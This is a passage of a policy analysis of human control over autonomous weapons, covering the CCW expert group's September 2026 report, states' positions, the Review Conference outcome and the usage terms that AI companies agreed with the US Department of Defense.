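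Commanders already vary the degree of human control to suit the setting, without a treaty requiring it. Britain's Brimstone missile was designed for use against columns of tanks and originally searched for armoured vehicles by itself. In 2007 it still worked as well as before, but its autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

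A weakness of the model is that its scale measures only what Estonia and Finland have called "the final interaction" between a person and the weapon before it applies force. With a close-in gun, the sailor with the veto has a few seconds to act, whereas the captain who switched on the automatic mode may have had hours to consider who else was using the airspace. The scale classes the gun as "veto" because of the sailor's role, even though the captain had most of the control.

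### What counts as the setting

In May 2025 the Chair of the expert group asked which contextual factors should determine the amount and timing of control. According to Varella, Ireland thought that a system on the open sea, with few civilians nearby, might need less direct control than one in a city. It wanted more human judgement where lawful targets are hard to distinguish from other people, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers. Ireland would also consider whether the technology behaves predictably and can reliably comply with distinction and proportionality. It would prohibit any weapon over which people could not keep suitable control.

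France paid closer attention to the software. Its list included the system's transparency, how it learns, the data and criteria it uses, and which functions it can perform by itself. It added that environments and targets may change over time. Ireland also treated duration as a factor. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the group in August 2026 that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates.

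These factors can conflict. A military radar in a town is easy to recognise but has civilians all around it. A fishing boat on the open sea may look like a small attack craft, though few civilians are near it. Neither government explained how to weigh one factor against another. To estimate the risk of mistaken identity, planners can multiply some of the factors, as in the example of the lorries, but they have to account separately for civilians near a correctly identified target.

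Attackers also have to predict part of the setting. In September 2026, Singapore objected to draft wording that would have had attackers "determine" the circumstances of an engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that they can determine only the intended or expected circumstances, because the weather may change and the enemy may act differently than expected. Singapore was commenting on one sentence of the draft, but its point applies to any graded rule. If a rule permits automatic fire only where no airliners fly, it must also specify what the crew should do when they are no longer sure, and the safe choice is to return to the stricter level of control.

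Human Rights Watch had a more basic objection. It accepted that context might be a factor, but thought the level of human control should determine which contexts are acceptable, not the reverse. The difference can seem minor, because requiring a person to choose the target in a town forbids the same thing as keeping any weapon that chooses its own targets out of towns.

When control becomes difficult, it matters whether an army starts from the setting or from the control it has. Suppose that jamming over a city stops operators from seeing what their drones see. If the army takes the setting as given, it may argue that close control is not feasible there, so less of it is appropriate. If it instead lets the control it has determine where it can use the drones, it must keep them out of the city. France's wish for a way to deactivate a weapon "when it is feasible" allows the first argument.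 Human Rights Watch's approach, which starts from control, is safer because control is often hardest to keep in crowded and jammed places, where civilians have the most to lose from a mistake.

It also warned that a weapon, once it exists, is likely to spread or be misused. A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an army launches 950 munitions over empty desert, each with a 1% chance of a wrongful strike, and 50 over towns, each with a 50% chance. It should expect 9.5 wrongful strikes in the desert and 25 in the towns. The towns would account for only one launch in twenty but nearly three-quarters of the wrongful strikes, so the weapon's good record in the desert would be a poor guide to the harm it does.

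The ICRC has a similar fear about autonomous weapons that target people. It expects that police forces and armed groups might acquire them, and it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would therefore ban such weapons in every setting rather than vary the degree of control by setting. The argument from misuse is strongest for small, cheap munitions and much weaker for a naval gun that weighs several tonnes.

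### Four weapons compared

The next table shows who or what performs each stage of the OODA loop in four typical attacks. The last column applies the UN definition of September 2026 together with an understanding that the Chair read into the record on 4 September. According to the UN transcript, the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, but not one sent against a specific target, or against a group, such as a particular formation, that the people behind the attack "have themselves determined."

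| Case | Observes | Orients | Decides | Acts | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | The gun's radar | The gun's computer | The computer, unless the crew stops it | The gun | Yes |
| Loitering munition hunting radars | Its receiver | Its processor, using a profile that people set | A commander orders the launch; the munition picks the radar | The munition | Usually |
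| Drone that locks on after an operator's choice | Its camera and the operator | The operator | The operator | The drone | No |
| Crewed aircraft with a machine-made target list | Sensors and software | Mostly software | An officer approves the target | The crew | No |

The three positions would add the following to the existing law of war.

| Case | Strike-only | Stage-neutral | Whole-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
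| Close-in gun | Special limits on the weapon | The captain controls when and where automatic mode runs | Also tested threat rules, independent airspace data and a usable veto |
| Radar-hunting munition | Special limits on the weapon | A judgement at launch, with limits on area, time and target | Also a check on how staff located the radar, and confirmation before the dive |
| Locking drone | Nothing, unless it can switch targets | The operator's choice | Also a check on the intelligence that sent it there |
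| Crewed aircraft | Nothing | An informed judgement by somebody before the strike | People test the software, set its cut-off and check each target independently |

The three positions differ least over the gun. The definition probably covers it even though it mostly fires at missiles with no one aboard, because its rounds can also kill a pilot. But a treaty can cover a weapon without banning it, and the ICRC lists missiles among the objects it would let autonomous weapons attack. Supporters of all three positions can accept automatic fire if the captain uses it only in suitable waters. Supporters of the whole-cycle position have to interpret that position a little loosely, and rely on people having tested in advance how the gun classifies threats.

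Some critics would still object that control is meaningful only while the tempo stays within human cognitive limits, as the Interagency Institute told the May 2025 meeting. This argument, like Sharkey's objection to the short veto, is much stronger in a busy strait in peacetime than during a real salvo in mid-ocean.

The dispute over the radar-hunting munition is about timing. Supporters of the stage-neutral position would accept a careful launch, while supporters of the whole-cycle position would want someone to confirm the radar before the munition dives. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also lean towards having a person choose the target, because the weapon loiters. The difference is small in an empty valley, but in a town it may affect whether anyone notices a family beside the antenna. A graded rule could therefore accept the launch judgement for a short search of the valley and require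 confirmation over video in the town.

An air force might try to avoid the definition by describing its target as "the battery in that valley", which sounds like a particular formation. Norway read the exclusion narrowly, giving as examples a single vehicle with a known licence plate and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. A battery that staff have located might qualify, but the munition dives at any radar with the right signal, including one that another unit brings into the valley an hour later. A better test than the wording of the order is whether the munition would ignore an identical radar that nobody had chosen. If it wouldn't, people have chosen only a category of target.

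The locking drone causes the least disagreement. The operator sees a particular vehicle and chooses it seconds before impact, and the drone only pursues it. Israel argued in September that who determines the target matters more than the precise moment, while Norway wanted the circumstances of the engagement to count as well, and this drone passes either test. But if its software could replace a lost target with another, the definition would apply. Supporters of the whole-cycle position would also ask why the drone was over that road, but an operator watching an armoured vehicle fire from a trench line can largely answer that from the picture.

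The crewed aircraft looks like the most traditional of the four cases but divides the positions most. Software searches phone data and proposes a man as a fighter, an officer approves the name, and a crew bombs his house. A strike-only rule would add nothing, because people already carry out the engagement. The stage-neutral position requires an informed human judgement but does not assign it to anyone. The crew may assume that headquarters investigated the man, while the officer, with twenty seconds per name, assumes that the software did, and both can hold these beliefs honestly. Only the whole-cycle position makes someone responsible for how the name got onto the list.

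This attack rates differently on the five-level scale depending on whose control is assessed. A person in the cockpit starts the attack by hand, which seems close to the ideal. But the officer who put the man on the strike schedule only approved a machine's selection, which Sharkey considers unacceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow approval for targets planned in advance because they think people have already made the targeting decisions at the planning stage. If software wrote the list, that reason no longer holds, and by their logic the strict default should apply to the officer.

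Suppose the army replaces the crew with a swarm of munitions that tracks everyone on the list by phone signal. On Norway's reading, the definition covers this swarm because enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group of targets. Special limits would apply, and the ICRC's proposed ban would forbid the attack. If the army assigns each munition one person from the list, the exclusion may apply again. In all three versions, the same software proposes the same people, and the same officer spends twenty seconds on each.

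A supporter of the strike-only position can reply that a crew may see children in the yard and turn back, while the munitions might not. This protects bystanders and is a good reason to keep people involved in the strike, but it does not protect someone whom the software has mistaken for a fighter.

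## What have governments and AI companies agreed to?

By December 2026 governments had agreed on some wording about human control of autonomous weapons, but not on whether to make it binding. The companies that supply AI models to armed forces have been arguing over their own terms, which are narrower but written into contracts. Most of these commitments concern the strike, and few would help a person whom software has wrongly put on a target list.

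### The report of 4 September

The expert group in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus on the last evening of its three-year mandate. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that states could later put into a treaty or a political declaration, or not use. That week, Portugal and France reminded other delegations that the group was not negotiating a treaty. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached agreement.

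The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's Review Conference, the Chair said the central provision requires control and human judgement so that armed forces comply with the law of armed conflict when using these weapons. He said the text also specifies how people exercise judgement and control, and sets out ways to reduce risk at various points in a weapon's life cycle (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript). Italy's delegate told the same meeting that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly".

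The report covers only weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25 and does not specify the stage at which a person must act. The word "indirectly" presumably allows a commander to exercise control by setting limits before launch. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has the same scope and treats timing the same way, which may be why American delegates could call the paragraphs on the human role "critical advances in our collective thinking".

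The word order also matters. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", where "human" naturally describes both nouns. Delegates now speak of "control and human judgement", where it describes only "judgement". The change looks like a way to accommodate the United States, which refuses the term "human control", because a government can accept the new wording and still maintain that a machine's own safeguards are a form of control. France, however, told the preparatory meeting that the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. Both governments joined the consensus, but they may have understood the wording differently.

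### What changed between December and September

The table compares the December 2025 draft, the July 2026 draft and the adopted text. The last column relies on what delegations told the preparatory meeting.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four measures | Control and human judgement |
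| Limit to military objects | States "should" ensure it | Removed | Absent |
| Ban on weapons that target people | None | None | None |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | Not retained |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not in those words | Required | Removed |
| Legal review after significant modifications | States "should" ensure it | Included | Removed |
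| Duty not to make or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall" observe it | Included | Removed |

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS listed five measures for keeping people in control:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
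- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, with use restricted to military objects

The draft also asked states to ensure human judgement and control across a weapon's whole life cycle, from design and testing to use. But it would not have required anyone to check the intelligence behind a particular attack.

The phrase that delegations now use, "control and human judgement", omits the December wording's "context-appropriate". This could make the rule stricter, because no government can argue that its context called for less control, but it also removes the idea that some places call for more. The December wording clearly accommodated Ireland's argument that a weapon in a city needs closer control than one on the open sea. The current phrase leaves the amount of control open, so a single careful decision at launch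 might satisfy it over a market town as well as over a desert.

By July, the draft no longer contained the limit to military objects. The ICRC objected that this removal, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. The two omissions are connected because soldiers are not objects. Read literally, the limit would have kept autonomous weapons from attacking soldiers as well as civilian objects such as buses, even though no draft in the table expressly banned targeting people. It was only a "should", and military powers could have read it loosely. Still, it was the only provision that would have settled in advance what such a weapon may attack, and its removal leaves more to the judgement of whoever launches the weapon.

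The July draft still required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC had asked states to keep this requirement and the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, because together they put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Both were later dropped. Brazil complained that all previous versions had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. That is not quite right, since the December draft used none of those words, but it did require the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate its effects.

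For anyone who accepts control before launch, predictability is the worst thing to lose. As in the example of the lorries, planners who do not know a weapon's error rate cannot judge whether a search area is small enough. Governments that want to rely on early control therefore have the most reason to insist on predictability, yet the complaints about losing it came from other governments.

A smaller change also weakened the text. The December draft asked states to ensure, through testing and training, that the responsible commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft would instead ensure that these things *can* be understood. His later summary of the adopted report uses the same wording. A manual could satisfy that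 wording even if nobody read it. If the Patriot crews in 2003 had been given a complete account of how their software classified missiles, that might have been enough, even if nobody had taught them to doubt the software.

Two more provisions concerned changes to the weapon. Norway regretted that the report does not require a human to authorise material modifications to mission and target parameters, and Ireland regretted that it leaves out the legal review of modified systems. Suppose an officer sends a munition to search 5 km², and its software later widens the area because it has found nothing. The officer judged only the original area. Existing law would still apply, and an investigator might well blame whoever fielded the munition, but a clear rule would have stopped the army from building in this feature.

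On 3 September, the Chair deleted the paragraph containing the duty not to manufacture or transfer unlawful weapons. He said some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The Chair's reasoning is defensible for a non-binding text, though it meant dropping the provision because it was too close to law.

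### The objections on each side

The Lieber Institute reports that American delegates argued in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require standards such as "context-appropriate" or "meaningful" control, and that setting them could needlessly restrict legitimate capabilities. They opposed applying such standards at every stage of a weapon's life cycle. In September they described their remaining concerns as technical. They wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear where it went beyond the law. After the adoption they said more time was needed on how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modifications.

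Russia accepts the term "human control" more readily than the United States does. It told the preparatory meeting that such control is an important means of complying with the law, but it sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war.

Israel called the report a significant milestone, but its main point was that the recommendations and "possible elements" do not prejudge the nature of any outcome.

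Turkey made the most specific statement, hours before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It read paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier. It took the word "must" in the text to reflect only each state's existing obligations. Turkey has not joined the First Additional Protocol, so it considers itself bound by fewer obligations than most states. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and did not want the report read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data.

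Turkey's point about constant control is fair, and hardly any government had asked for constant control. But its statement as a whole removes most of what the provision could add. If "control and human judgement" means only what the law already required, and the law requires different things of different states, the provision changes nobody's duties. The agreed wording could plausibly still shape how military lawyers write manuals and review weapons, which is how many non-binding texts have their effect, but this works best when governments agree on what the words mean.

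The governments that wanted more had different complaints. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human judgement and control, and firmer provisions on bias. Panama objected that the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and did not mention ethics. Norway said the task of deciding "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie" was still ahead. The ICRC welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force, but thought the report mostly restates general rules and gives little direction to those who develop and use the weapons.

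That last complaint seems to me the right one to press.

An officer planning a strike already knows that the law of war applies, but lacks answers to questions such as how long a munition may search after the last look at the area. The drafts came closer to answering these questions than the adopted text does.

Even the disappointed governments wanted to keep the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) holds that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Brazil, Norway and Ireland took the same position on behalf of 47 states, as did Algeria for the African parties. An earlier Brazilian-led statement had 42 supporters, including France and Germany, but Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* notes that the British government did not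 join it.

### From the General Assembly to the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support was similar in December 2024, when the Assembly adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions do not oblige states to change how they fight.

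The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons make decisions by consensus, and in November they had to decide what the expert group would do next. Seven governments from several regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol is a binding treaty attached to the convention. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of that period.

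Many governments had already rejected another round of discussion. Ireland, Brazil and Mexico did so at the preparatory meeting in September. Panama suggested that if the group received a similar mandate anyway, it should meet for at most five days. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished, and concluded that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted time for structured deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies. China supports a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* takes this to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. The September report supplied a working definition,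 which makes that condition harder to invoke, though paragraph 25 expressly allows changes.

The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended on 21 November, a day late. According to Jurist, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states instead kept Schialer's timetable, which gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but dropped the commitment to a protocol. They will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting ends.

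During the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

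Both descriptions are defensible. The new mandate is to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one, which gives delegates something definite to finish. But leaving its legal form open affects the drafting. A government that expects a political declaration can accept generous wording on human control because the wording won't be legally binding, while one that expects a treaty will bargain over each verb. If delegates don't know which they are writing, cautious governments will presumably bargain as if it were a treaty, and ambitious ones may have to accept those compromises even if the final document isn't binding.

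Midway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes them all as supporters in its headline, but Jurist describes them as supporting *or open to* negotiating one. Some of the states that are open to negotiating may object to much of the result. The 98 may also include states outside the convention, which has 128 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, of which 66 were parties.

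A majority could take the subject to another forum, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums. Singapore raised the main objection, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. This objection is not decisive, because the earlier bans put pressure on governments that never signed them, but it is stronger for autonomous weapons because a software setting is much easier to hide than a minefield.

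The new mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems, whichever forum is used. Unless the group changes the definition, an instrument produced in 2028 will not cover software that suggests people for an officer to target. The mandate also does not specify when a person must act. The dropped provisions on predictability, modified parameters and military objects could all return during drafting. Whether they do is probably a better measure of the drafting's success than the number of states that praise human control.

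### What Anthropic refused

Governments buy much of their most capable AI from private companies, which can refuse terms that no treaty forbids. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The department was already running Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, but Anthropic would not agree to the new terms without two exceptions. In late February Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to accept the terms without exceptions.

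The first exception was mass surveillance of Americans. The second was fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run them, though he did not object to them in principle and allowed that they might be important for defence. The company continued to support other military work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning.

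The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not dictate how the armed forces use a lawful product. The objection to supplier control has some merit, because voters can remove a government, whereas a company's red lines depend on its managers and investors. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Permission for any lawful use therefore includes them, subject to the directive's reviews.

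When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it heard the case. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not how much human control a weapon needs. The President's memorandum of 5 June then reduced suppliers' leverage by barring companies from disabling deployed models.

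Anthropic's exception is a narrow, strike-only rule. It applies when a model both selects and engages targets without human involvement. It does not cover a model that merges intelligence, ranks targets or matches them to munitions, as long as a person approves the result. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran began the day after the deadline, and Claude was helping to rank targets there, according to the press reports cited earlier.

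The exception implies that somebody must take part before the weapon strikes, but it sets no minimum for what they do, so an officer who spends twenty seconds on each name is in the loop. It is less clear whether a sailor with a few seconds to veto an attack would count, since that person is not out of the loop *entirely*.

Amodei's reason for the exception, that models are too unreliable to choose a target and fire, also raises doubts about a use the exception does not cover: choosing targets for an officer who seldom rejects them. The company can answer that the officer may catch errors, but the exception requires none of the conditions for a real review. The exception may also lapse as models become more reliable, whereas the ICRC's moral objection to machines that target people would still apply.

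### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a person to approve. The second part could in principle cover the approval of a target before a strike. But the clause applies only where another rule already requires human control or approval, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement. OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the clause would not weaken if the Pentagon later loosened the directive.

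The company also cited a physical safeguard. It supplies its models through the cloud and not for installation on weapons, so a munition that has lost its data link could not use them to find a target. This limits the last stage of an attack but not the earlier ones, because staff would draw up a target list at a headquarters with a good connection.

xAI reportedly accepted any lawful use on classified networks without a comparable exception. Google's agreement, as the press described it in April, also allows any lawful government purpose, but records that its models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and it mentions target selection expressly. Taken at face value, that covers more of the decision cycle than Anthropic's exception does. However, the agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and "not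 intended" is the language of a product label. An officer could disregard it without the company learning of it, much less being able to object.
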